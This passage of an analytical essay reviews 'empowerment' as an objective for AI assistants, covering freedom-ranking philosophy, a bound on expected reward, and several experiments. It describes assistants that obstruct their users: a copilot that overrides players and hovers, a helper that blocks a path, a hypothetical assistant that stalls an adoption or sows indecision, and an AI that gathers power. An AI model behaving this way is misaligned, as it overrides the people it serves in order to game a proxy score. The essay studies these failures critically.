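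Foster weakened the axioms other than the first to see whether the resulting rankings would still ignore what the options are. If adding a second option need only leave freedom no lower than before, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets offer equal freedom. If removing a shared option may also change a comparison, sets can be ranked by counting options up to a cap, beyond which more options add no freedom. All these rankings still ignore what the options are. Foster concludes that the first axiom is responsible, because it treats a single wonderful option and a single dreadful one as offering equal freedom.

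In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it ranks situations the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's count. Their axioms therefore give empowerment some justification, but relying on them means accepting the first one.

In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, the economist Amartya Sen called it "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences". Foster gives an example based on Sen's. One set contains three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another contains three that are bad, awful and dismal. Everyone prefers any option in the first set to any option in the second, but counting the options ranks the sets equal. If the second set gains a fourth option that is also dismal, counting ranks that set higher. Empowerment also ranks it higher, giving it 2 bits and the first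 set 1.58.

The obvious repair, ranking each set by its best option, requires an assistant to know what the person prefers, which is knowledge that empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. The other options in the set also have no effect on the ranking. Foster imagines a graduate, Jill, who would choose civil engineering from a long list of careers. On this ranking, she would be no worse off if civil engineering were the only career open to her.

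### When two options are really different

Pattanaik and Xu also noticed a problem that arises even if all the options are good. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one, though each set has two options. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, gives the starker example of a government that permits only heterosexual marriage but offers many fonts and layouts for the licence. Its citizens have many marriage options but almost no range. Similarly, a fridge with 500 identical cans of Coke hardly offers more freedom than one with 50. But if the state description records which can a person takes, the larger fridge scores 9.0 bits and the smaller one 5.6.

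Ian Carter, who drew the distinction between value-free and value-neutral concepts, hoped to deal with this by measuring freedom physically. On his account, a person's freedom depends on how much they can change their surroundings. If they can already wash their clothes with one brand of washing powder, a second brand that works just as well adds almost nothing except the freedom to take a different box off the shelf. If this is right, similar options count for less without anyone having to judge which differences are important.

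Garnett finds two faults in this. First, as the philosopher Matthew Kramer pointed out, Carter's own formula counts combinations of actions, so it counts washing clothes twice, once with each brand. Carter accepted that the formula might need to change. Second, even with a changed formula, physical effects would not capture some differences in variety. Suppose one restaurant offers fifty different wines and another offers fifty merlots, all at the same price and strength. Drinking any of the bottles has much the same physical effects, but the first list is plainly more varied.

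An engineer who describes states by the positions of objects does something close to what Carter proposed. This description would probably favour the key over the remote, because walking into another room moves a whole body, while changing the channel mostly alters the light from a screen. The economist Robert Sugden, whose objection Garnett discusses, asks "why privilege physics?" A biologist or an artist would divide up the changes differently.

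If physics doesn't determine which options are significantly different, something else must. Garnett argues that, at least for human actions, similarity always depends on people's practical interests. We feel that someone who can become a baseball pitcher or a poet has a wider choice than someone who can become a pitcher or a shortstop (another baseball position). If we sorted careers by first letter, pitcher and poet would be in the same group and shortstop in another. We don't sort them that way because the first letter of a job title doesn't matter to people's lives. Calling two options "significantly different" is therefore a value judgement, even when everyone agrees on it.

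This matters more when the judgement is more contested. In another of Garnett's examples, one person can use a contraceptive from either of two packets, while another can use a contraceptive or have an abortion. People who disagree bitterly about abortion can still agree that the second person has the wider range of options. A state description that merged the two packets would still reflect a value judgement, but one that both sides could accept. They might not agree on how many bits to assign to television or to prayer.

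### Garnett's case for counting

Garnett nevertheless thinks a count belongs in any fair measure of freedom. His subject is the liberal state, which often has to compare policies by their effect on citizens' freedom without taking sides in disputes about how to live. It should not take sides because officials may be wrong about which options are valuable, because people learn from each other's experiments in living, and because it may be illegitimate to coerce someone on grounds they can reasonably reject.

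At first, these reasons favour variety over number. If someone is sure that the blue car is the best way to travel but might be wrong, a train is better insurance than a red car. But judgements of variety depend on values, so a state that relied on variety alone would be favouring one way of classifying options. Garnett therefore combines three measures: the value of particular options, their variety and their number. Counting the options gives some weight to those whose importance the current classification might miss. How much weight number deserves depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which people have to settle by argument.

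Sugden's deeper objection is that even counting options isn't neutral. Anyone counting them must first decide where one option ends and the next begins, and any sensible way of doing so reflects what people might normally want to choose. The count therefore leaves out ways of life that nobody has thought of yet. Sugden concludes that measures of opportunity are "biased against individuality and originality", which are what make opportunity valuable in John Stuart Mill's view.

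Carter replied that Sugden was asking for a measure justified without any appeal to values, which Carter considered impossible and unnecessary. Garnett thinks this misreads Sugden, who argues that Mill's values demand more neutrality than any measure could have, not that values can't justify a measure. Garnett's own answer to Sugden is that when we value room for individuality, we already have something fairly definite in mind, and we can ask which way of dividing up options best serves our reasons for valuing it. The dispute is then about which measure is best rather than whether measurement is possible.

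This answer keeps measurement possible, but it supports empowerment less than it may seem to. On Garnett's account, the right way to divide up options follows from moral reasons for caring about freedom, so a designer who adopts it has to defend those reasons. Garnett also suggests that the number of options may be a relatively small part of how well placed a person is, whereas an assistant that maximises empowerment alone uses nothing else. The difference between the number of options and their worth matters more when that number is being maximised. A ministry that sometimes overrates trivial options will make some bad decisions, but a capable optimiser would look for the easiest way to raise the count, and adding a new font for the marriage licence is easier than changing the marriage law.

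### From counts to weights

An assistant that doesn't know a person's preferences could try to respect every preference the person might have. Foster describes a ranking of this kind, in which one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under each of those preferences. This is about as neutral as a ranking can be, but it leaves most comparisons open. If the person might rank the options in any order, it ranks two sets only when one contains the other. The key and the remote together rank above the remote alone, but the remote and the key can't be ranked against each other.

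Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995 that any two sets of options could be compared by giving each possible preference a probability. The value of a set is the satisfaction the person can expect from its best option once they know what they want. Foster illustrates this with a film fan who is equally likely to be in the mood for dancing or for fights. A film full of dancing scores 5 in the first mood and −5 in the second, a film full of fights scores −3 and 3, and a film with some of each scores 0 in both. A choice between the dance film and the fight film is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4, because the fan gets a suitable film in either mood. A choice between the dance film and the mixed film is worth only (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, although counting the options gives both pairs the same value, 1 bit.

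Arrow's method can also give the same ranking as counting options. Suppose that every ordering of the options is equally likely, and that an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. If there are three options in total, a set of one is worth 2 on average, any set of two is worth 2.67, and the full set is worth 3, so a set's value depends only on its size. Under this reading, counting options means assuming that a person is equally likely to want any of them, which Foster considers unrealistic.

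### A theorem that links empowerment to reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* makes a similar assumption in order to prove that empowering people helps them get what they want. Let $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ be the person's effective empowerment, which depends on their actual behaviour, summed over time with later amounts discounted by $\gamma$. Let $J$ be the total reward that the person can expect while working with the assistant, averaged over all the things they might want. The theorem, rearranged, states that if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, then

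$$J \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma},$$

where $e \approx 2.72$. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the better action. They are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the reward they can expect after it. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ does so 95% of the time.

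The proof has two main steps. First, over a very long horizon, a person's present actions are linked to distant states only through what the person wants, so the actions can't carry more information about those states than about the person's wants. Second, a noisily rational person's actions reveal their wants only if some actions serve those wants better than others. Someone for whom every action is equally good chooses at random, and an observer learns nothing. So if actions carry a lot of information, the person must have something to gain by choosing well, and the proof uses this to derive a minimum for their expected reward.

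The minimum is lower for people with a high $\beta$. They respond strongly even to small differences in reward, so their actions can carry information when little is at stake.

Besides noisy rationality, the theorem assumes that every state is reachable. The proof uses this to conclude that the distant future does not depend on the person's present situation. A game that restarts from a random position meets the condition automatically, but nobody can undo a death, a birth or a broken promise. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an assistant's help with irreversible decisions, where a guarantee would matter most. It also gives no threshold for how close to 1 $\gamma$ has to be, so it is unclear whether it covers the standard setting of 0.9 in the paper's experiments.

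### What uniform rewards assert about human aims

The theorem's remaining assumption, about what people want, is that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states in the description is equally likely. So before the assistant learns anything about a person, it expects no state to matter to them more than any other. For example, it considers them as likely to value a world in which a particular shoe is on the kitchen table as one in which their child is well.

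Real aims don't fit this assumption. Most people want food, company and freedom from pain, and hardly anyone cares where the shoe is. The assumption also depends on how the outcomes are described. If the list contains four rooms and 64 channels, the theorem assumes that, on average, 64/68, or 94%, of the reward lies in watching television. Merging the channels into a single state called "watching television" reduces the share to one fifth. Thorstad's Dreamland, with its many harmless internal states, relied on the same effect.

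The paper acknowledges that people's rewards might follow another pattern. Its argument can handle other patterns, but in general it then needs a correction term that favours the states more likely to matter to people. Someone would have to specify those states or learn them from behaviour. The assistant still wouldn't need to know the goal of the particular person it is helping, but it would need a view of what people in general tend to want.

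### A minimum for the average

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a lower bound on expected reward, so maximising empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum without ensuring that the reward itself rises. If $\beta = e$, the bound is $J \ge \sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$. An assistant that raises $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ from 0.04 to 0.09 then raises the minimum from 0.2 to 0.3. But the person's actual expected reward could still fall from 0.6 to 0.35, since each figure is above the bound at the time.

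The bound also applies to an average over aims. According to the paper, the aims may belong to different people, or they may represent uncertainty about what one person wants. Suppose ten people share a building. One wants silence, and each of the others wants a different noisy activity. An assistant can turn the building into a silent reading room, which allows only one outcome and so gives 0 bits of empowerment, or into a hall where whoever is using it can start any of the nine activities, which gives 3.2 bits. The hall suits nine of the ten aims and the reading room suits only one, so the option with more empowerment also does better on average, but it leaves the person who wanted silence without it.

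If the building has only one user, the ten aims are ten guesses about what that user wants. Choosing the hall is then a reasonable bet, but a user who wanted silence loses that silence to serve nine aims they don't have.

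## Experiments in which an AI maximises one person's empowerment

Since 2016, researchers have built several assistants that act to increase someone else's empowerment, or a quantity close to it. Most have helped only simulated people. The evidence about real users comes from two studies, one with 20 volunteers and one with 18, which used a video game and a pair of programming exercises.

### Game companions and robot laws

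The earliest of the assistants was a video-game character. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, set out to build a companion for games whose levels and rules keep changing, where scripted behaviour often fails. Their test game was a small dungeon in which the player, the companion and some enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. On its turn, the companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

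$$0.5\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{player}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{companion}}.$$

The middle term is the companion's influence on what the player will sense, which gives it a reason to stay where it can help.

When an enemy aimed at the player, the companion shot the enemy, because a dead player has no empowerment. When one more hit would have killed the player and the companion was also in danger, the companion sacrificed itself, although nobody had scripted either response.

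The plain formula also produced bad behaviour. In many games, a wounded character moves and shoots as well as a healthy one until its health reaches zero. A companion that looked only two turns ahead therefore ignored attacks on a player who had plenty of health left. Guckelsberger and colleagues changed the calculation so that a wounded character's actions were more likely to fail, so every injury reduced empowerment. The companion also tended to back away from the player because the player could in principle shoot it, so they excluded player actions that would probably kill the companion from the calculation.

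Both changes are sensible, but they came from the designers' idea that a good companion protects people before they are close to death and trusts them not to attack it. The designers also found the three weights by experiment. They judged the companion by watching it in a few staged scenes, and left for later work the question of whether people would enjoy playing with it. A follow-up, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), used the same calculation to create enemies that act to reduce the player's empowerment.

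In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) made the more ambitious proposal of expressing the ideas behind Isaac Asimov's fictional laws in terms of information. The laws require a robot to keep people from harm, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots can't easily apply a word like "harm", and even courts argue about what it means. Salge and Polani used the human's empowerment to represent protection, the robot's own empowerment to represent self-preservation, and the human's influence on the robot to represent obedience. They illustrated this with simple scenarios. They did not claim that it was a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treated these properties as secondary to the robot's main job.

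Their proposal removes an evaluative word from the robot's instructions, but losing empowerment is not the same as being harmed. Pain that leaves someone able to do everything they could do before does not reduce their empowerment. A surgeon who puts a patient under anaesthetic reduces the patient's empowerment to zero for an hour, so a robot with a short horizon would have a reason to interfere.

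### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues compared an assistant that maximises empowerment with one that infers the person's goal. A simulated person on a grid tried to reach a goal cell, but blocks too heavy for the person to move stood in the way. Each assistant could push a block into any adjacent free cell, and could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. The inference assistant kept a list of candidate goals and updated their probabilities after each of the person's moves. The empowerment assistant tried to increase the number of distinct arrangements of person and blocks that could follow.

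Each assistant had 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and a trial failed if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps. These are the results when the person started in the centre of the grid with a block on every side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
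| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximises the variance of end states | 100% | 6.7 |

When the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one, inference was the best method, and the person needed about half as many steps as with the empowerment assistant. With a wrong or very long list, inference failed about half the time. The gap in success rates was much smaller when the person started in a corner behind two blocks, where inference with such a list succeeded in 90% to 92% of trials and empowerment in 100%.

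Inference failed because the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, the assistant inferred nothing new from this, and neither made any further progress. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would have moved the block, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. But a better inference method might also have solved the problem, because a person standing still next to a block is fairly strong evidence that the goal is under it.

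The puzzle also suits empowerment unusually well. Every goal was a cell, so anything that let the person reach more cells also let them reach more goals, and none of the simulated people wanted the blocks to stay where they were.

### Landing with a copilot

Du and colleagues tested the idea on real people using Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program received the player's commands and could override them. It wasn't given the location of the flags, but it stored the player's last 20 commands.

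Du and colleagues trained two versions of the copilot, both rewarded for landing at the right site. One also received a small bonus for the variance of the lander's end positions across ten simulated random flights, which the researchers used as a substitute for empowerment.

The first tests paired the copilots with simulated pilots that had different weaknesses. One pilot, which chose a wrong action 30% of the time, landed successfully in 8.5% of games with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. Another repeated its previous action 85% of the time, and its success rate was almost the same with either copilot (38.4% with the ordinary one and 37.3% with the empowerment one).

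Then 20 people played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 practice games. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and Du and colleagues varied the order. The average success rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Participants also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, rating it 6.4 out of 7, against 5.55 for the ordinary copilot.

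Whether the empowerment copilot gave participants more control is less clear. They rated their control at 4.7 with it and 3.6 with the other copilot, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. In their comments, participants described a steadier lander but less control over the left and right thrusters. The bonus depends on where the lander could go, regardless of who is steering, so a copilot can raise the bonus while taking some control away from the person it is supposed to empower.

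When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the player couldn't land. Maximising the bonus is therefore unsafe even in this simple game. A lander in the air can still reach many places, but one that has landed stays where it is, so the bonus favours staying in the air over landing. It is neutral only between landing sites, such as between a player who wants to land on the left and one who wants to land on the right.

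The landing reward kept the successful copilot from hovering, and that reward came from designers who knew that the aim of the game was to land. They also used that aim to set the weight of the empowerment bonus, trying values from 0.00001 to 10 and keeping 0.001, which gave the best results with the simulated pilots. The doubled success rate is good evidence that a little empowerment helps an assistant already rewarded for succeeding at the task, but much weaker evidence about an assistant rewarded only for empowerment.

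### Giving another agent more choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, removed the task reward, except for a small penalty in one experiment for leaving the playing area. They also wanted a helper that could learn by watching, whereas Du and colleagues' method needs a simulator to try out possible futures. Their helper maximises the "choice" of another agent, the leader. They measure choice as the number of states the leader might reach within a given time, or as the entropy of those states under the leader's usual behaviour. This entropy equals the leader's effective empowerment only in a world without randomness.

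The helper and the leader share a world, so a naive version of the score would also rise when the helper moved around. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevented this by holding the helper's actions fixed when they calculated the entropy.

In one grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch with a long horizon and enough weight on later choices, but did nothing useful with a short horizon and little weight on them.

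In another grid, the door was always open and the apple was in a dead end, so the leader needed only a clear path. A helper with a short horizon that gave a lot of weight to later choices blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few places to go once inside. With a longer horizon, the helper no longer did this, because the leader could enter and leave the dead end within that horizon.

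Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method from Du and colleagues on the same pair of grids at three horizons, and none worked in both. At three steps, the method opened the door but also blocked the dead end. At one step, it left the path clear but didn't open the door, and at twelve steps it failed both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this is because the estimate mixes the two agents' empowerment.

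The leader wanted an apple in both grids. Someone who knew that could immediately see which horizons were too short, but a helper that knew nothing about the leader's aims would have no way to tell.

For larger environments, the experiments used a measure that needs less computation, called immediate choice, which is the entropy of the leader's next action. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice was low while it waited for a partner and high when it could head for several apples. A helper that maximised this score eventually got the leader about as much reward as a helper trained on the leader's reward directly.

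In a game of tag, three helpers trained to raise the leader's choice score learned to get between the leader and its pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the choice score changes at every step, while the shared reward gave the helpers feedback mainly when a pursuer caught the leader.

Every leader in these experiments was a program. In foraging and tag, the researchers also calculated the helper's reward directly from the leader's action probabilities, which nobody has for a human. Immediate choice is also a strange thing to maximise for a person, because someone hesitating between five exits scores higher than someone walking confidently towards the right one. An assistant could therefore raise the score by making people less sure what to do.

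### Learning what a person's actions change

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* maximises effective empowerment, so variety in a person's actions counts only if it affects what happens later. It learns from recordings of the person and the assistant acting together:

1. The system picks a moment from the recordings and a state that really did follow it, a random number of steps later. It also makes false pairs by matching moments with later states that belong to other moments.
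2. One neural network turns each later state $g$ into a list of numbers, $\psi(g)$. Another does the same for each moment, using the state $s$, the assistant's action $a^R$ and the person's action $a^H$, to give $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$. A third, $\phi'(s,a^R)$, leaves out the person's action.
3. Training adjusts the networks so that the lists match closely for true pairs and poorly for false ones. Researchers call this contrastive learning.
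4. The assistant's reward is the improvement in the match that comes from knowing what the person did:

$$r = \left(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\right)^{\!\top}\psi(g) \;\approx\; \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g\mid s,a^R)} + \text{constant}.$$

5. The assistant uses ordinary reinforcement learning to collect more of this reward, and the new recordings go back into step 1.

Suppose a person in a corridor turns left or right equally often. Because of obstacles, a left turn leads to the kitchen 80% of the time and to the garden 20% of the time, and a right turn does the reverse. If they turn left and reach the kitchen, the probability of reaching it after a left turn divided by its overall probability is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 0.68 bits. If they turn left and reach the garden, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives −1.32 bits. The average over all outcomes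 is 0.28 bits. An assistant that cleared the obstacles, so that each turn always led to the intended place, would raise the average to 1 bit.

The new method did as well as Du and colleagues' method on the easiest version of their block puzzle, which has two blocks, but took longer to learn. On harder versions, with up to ten blocks, it did much better than their method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

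The larger test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the human's part. The comparison included an assistant that tried to infer the human's reward from behaviour. The scores were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
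| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment had the best score in all three kitchens. But the random assistant matched reward inference in two kitchens and easily beat it in the third, so the experiment was a weak test of good goal inference. The random assistant is the more informative comparison, and effective empowerment beat it by 21%, 40% and 32%.

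In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Filling that pot first might have produced a meal sooner, but adding to the human's pot gave the human's choice more effect.

These scores are direct evidence that a cook with more effective empowerment can also get more done. The paper's theorem guarantees only a minimum average reward, under strong assumptions. The scores provide little evidence about real cooks, as the paper acknowledges. The assistant has to observe the human's actions, which can be hard outside a game. It also learns by trial and error, so a real cook would have to tolerate its mistakes while it learns.

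### A coding assistant that stops when the text becomes unpredictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but later relies on a wrong guess, which the programmer has to fix after accepting the suggestion. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop where the programmer had a decision to make.

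Their method, called Empower, prepares training examples from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and looks at the text that actually came next. A language model gives the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word), and the method multiplies these probabilities together. The training example is the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a cut-off:

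$$i^* = \max\left\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta \,\right\}.$$

The designer chooses $\eta$, and the cut-off is $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. Their running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and then 0.43. With $\eta = 0.32$ the cut-off is 0.8, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop. With $\eta = 4$ the cut-off is 1/16, so it learns to continue past the fourth.

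The link to empowerment is a chain of approximations. Ellis and colleagues start from the effective empowerment of a programmer who types the next token, which is the information that the token carries about the later text. This can't exceed the entropy of the token, and they estimate the entropy from the single token that appears in the program:

$$I(\text{next token};\,\text{later text}) \;\le\; H(\text{next token}) \;\approx\; -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next token}).$$

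If a token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence, so little is lost if the assistant types it instead. But a token can be hard to predict without mattering much. It may be hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "result", for example, but the program works the same either way. The choice still counts as influence over the later text because the name keeps reappearing.

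The method also never measures whether the programmer has more influence after a suggestion than before. The argument for it is that a suggestion gets the programmer to the next real decision sooner. But Ellis and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$ in their version of effective empowerment, which leaves out all decisions after the present one. In the block puzzle experiments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, an assistant that looked only at the present step did far worse than one that also counted later steps.

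A language model, either Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the training programs, rather than people, as attempts at 4,138 problems from programming contests. So the assistant learned to write the parts of one model's code that another model could predict.

### More control or shorter suggestions?

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two small Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One assistant was trained with Empower, using $\eta = 4$. The other was the same language model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

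Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. Ellis and colleagues correctly describe this as a 31% higher acceptance rate, but participants turned down more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants.

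The two assistants also differed in how much they wrote. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, averaging 43.6 characters each, while the other made about 333, averaging 82.2. The average participant saw roughly 9,000 characters of suggested code from Empower and 27,000 from the other assistant. Participants accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower, the assistant they preferred, and 21 from the other. An assistant that interrupts less and gives people a third as much to read might well be more pleasant to use, regardless of how it affects their influence over the program.

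The figures for deleted text also fit this explanation. Participants later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per suggestion they accepted from Empower, 26% fewer than the 12.9 they deleted per accepted suggestion from the other assistant. But Empower's suggestions were 47% shorter, so if the accepted suggestions were of typical length, participants deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from Empower (22%) than from the other assistant (16%).

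Simulations offer some evidence that where a suggestion stops seems to matter as well as how long it is. Ellis and colleagues had one language model play the programmer on 554 contest problems while another assisted. The assistants they tested included Empower and an untrained one limited to ten tokens. With Gemma as the programmer and Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, the programmer accepted suggestions at nearly the same rate (67% for Empower and 65% for the ten-token assistant), but it solved 17.6% of the problems with Empower and only 6.4% with the ten-token assistant. Empower's advantage varied a lot between models. With Llama 3.3 70B as the programmer and Qwen3 8B as the assistant, the success rates were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

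The first version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* stated in its abstract that Empower raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% compared with a conventionally trained assistant. The abstract of the final version, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, omits this gain but keeps the 78% and 31% figures.

Even if a good stopping point explains the preference, the case for empowerment remains weak. Stopping when no longer confident is a sensible rule for any assistant meant to avoid mistakes, and it can be justified without information theory. The cut-off in the user study was also fairly loose. With $\eta = 4$, a training example could include three fifty-fifty choices in a row, since their combined probability of 1/8 is above 1/16. This is hard to reconcile with an assistant that leaves every real decision to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues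 chose this setting because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so human opinion did shape the assistant, although the training used none.

A better test would match the two assistants for the length and number of their suggestions and measure how often people got the program they wanted. The user study reports preferences, acceptances and deletions, which are only indirect signs of whether they did.

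The rule isn't neutral between programmers either. According to the final version's lay summary, the training text is what the model is "confident every human would write", which in practice means what is common in the model's training data. Someone who programs in the usual way gets a lot of correct help, while someone with an unusual style gets less help or suggestions that pull them back towards the usual style. This matters little in a code editor, where rejecting a suggestion takes one key. But Ellis and colleagues also expect the method to suit assistants that carry out predictable actions automatically, and a predictable action can still be important. Most people who open an insurance renewal notice may simply renew, but someone who was about to cancel would want to be asked.

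### Newer measures

Each of these assistants had one person or agent to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how the same kind of help can affect someone else nearby. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) replaces channel capacity, as the measure of empowerment, with people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. This draws on Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Like the earlier methods, it doesn't require the AI to know anyone's actual goals, which may change and may be impossible to identify from behaviour.

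A measure of this kind could give the key to four rooms more weight than the remote control with 64 channels if enough of the possible goals depended on leaving the room. The designer would then have to defend a list of goals, but other people could at least read and dispute that list more easily than a state description.

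## When a person's aims require giving up options

In Du and colleagues' block puzzle, more options could only help the person. But much of what people want, such as marrying, making a promise, having a child or taking a vow, involves giving up alternatives, often for good. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may therefore have a reason to get in the way. Cannell knows this but still thinks empowerment is nearly enough.

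### Cannell's argument

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell starts from evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, but a human brain goes through something like 100 billion cycles of activity between birth and reproducing, and no brain can plan each movement around a goal that distant. Cannell argues that evolution instead gave people drives that keep their options open, such as curiosity, status-seeking and fun, with sexual attraction as the main exception.

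The next step concerns planning. Let $V(w_t)$ be how much a person values the state of the world at time $t$, and $P(w_t)$ how much power they have in it. Let $f(\cdot)$ be the plan that makes the sum in brackets as large as possible, with later steps discounted by a factor $\beta$. Cannell claims that for a wide class of values,

$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_{t}\beta^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

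The more the distant future counts, the more the best plan for gaining power resembles the best plan for getting what the person values.

If that is right, an AI can skip the hardest part of learning human values. People's values drift, so errors in a detailed model of them grow with time, and Cannell warns that a powerful AI that locked in the wrong values could be disastrous. Power, however, stays useful whatever people come to value. A power-seeking AI would already have to estimate its own empowerment and understand other people, so a benevolent AI would only need to apply the same estimate to them. Cannell admits that both kinds of AI would begin by gathering power, so their early behaviour wouldn't show which was which.

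The "(almost)" in the title refers to short-term wants. An AI that maximised only someone's long-run empowerment would never approve of spending $100 on a nice meal. Cannell would therefore add a model of short-term wants, learned from people, and expects this to be much easier to build than a model of their long-term values. Cannell also thinks people give up options less often than they seem to. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and a tourist on a submarine trip gains knowledge and a good story. On this view, most spending converts one kind of option into another, though an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real loss of options.

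The weak point is taking the limit as the discount factor $\beta$ approaches 1. Suppose someone's savings grow by 5% a year, and they enjoy money in proportion to how much they spend. Waiting one more year multiplies the value of the eventual spending by $1.05\beta$. If $\beta = 0.9$, that is 0.945, so they should spend the money now. If $\beta = 0.99$, it is about 1.04, so waiting another year is always better and they never spend anything. The two plans converge here only because a sufficiently patient planner also keeps saving forever.

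Cannell agrees that mortality limits how far ahead people plan, but he expects a successful AI to remove that limit by helping people "upload", or move their minds into computers. He opens his post by asking readers what they would like to become in a thousand years, or a million. His argument for empowerment is much stronger for people who will live that long than for people who have forty years left and financial obligations to meet.

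### An adoption, measured in bits

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. The paper notes that having a child leaves a family with far fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that obstructs families trying to have children.

Suppose an adoption agency has approved a couple, and they only have to sign. They can spend next summer in any of 32 places if they don't adopt a child by then, or in any of 8 if they do. Before they sign, they can bring about any of 40 outcomes (32 summers without a child and 8 with one), or 5.3 bits. Once they have signed, 8 outcomes remain, or 3 bits.

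An assistant whose yearly reward is the couple's empowerment would have helped them get the agency's approval, which raised their score from 5 bits to 5.3. The couple wanted the approval only so they could use it, but the assistant would then try to stop them from signing, because never signing yields 53 bits over ten years and signing at once yields 30.

A richer description of family life doesn't solve the problem. If it also records which of 8 schools the child attends, the summers with a child become 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. But the undecided couple now has 32 + 64 = 96 outcomes, or 6.6 bits, so the assistant still stalls. In a world without randomness, someone who hasn't decided scores at least as high as someone who has, as long as waiting closes off no options, because they can do everything the other person can and more.

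Waiting usually closes off some options. Cannell makes this point about the copilot that hovered instead of landing: landing is the empowering choice because fuel is limited and years of life follow the landing. But a deadline only forces the assistant to choose, and it chooses the larger number of outcomes, whatever the couple wants. If the agency's offer expires on Friday, the assistant lets it lapse under the first description (32 outcomes against 8) and presses the couple to sign under the second (64 against 32).

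Cannell accepts some of this. An AI that maximised human empowerment might plausibly want people to upload themselves and the biological population to shrink. One that served only a narrow group might try to end reproduction. Cannell sees the first outcome as continuing a trend in richer societies.

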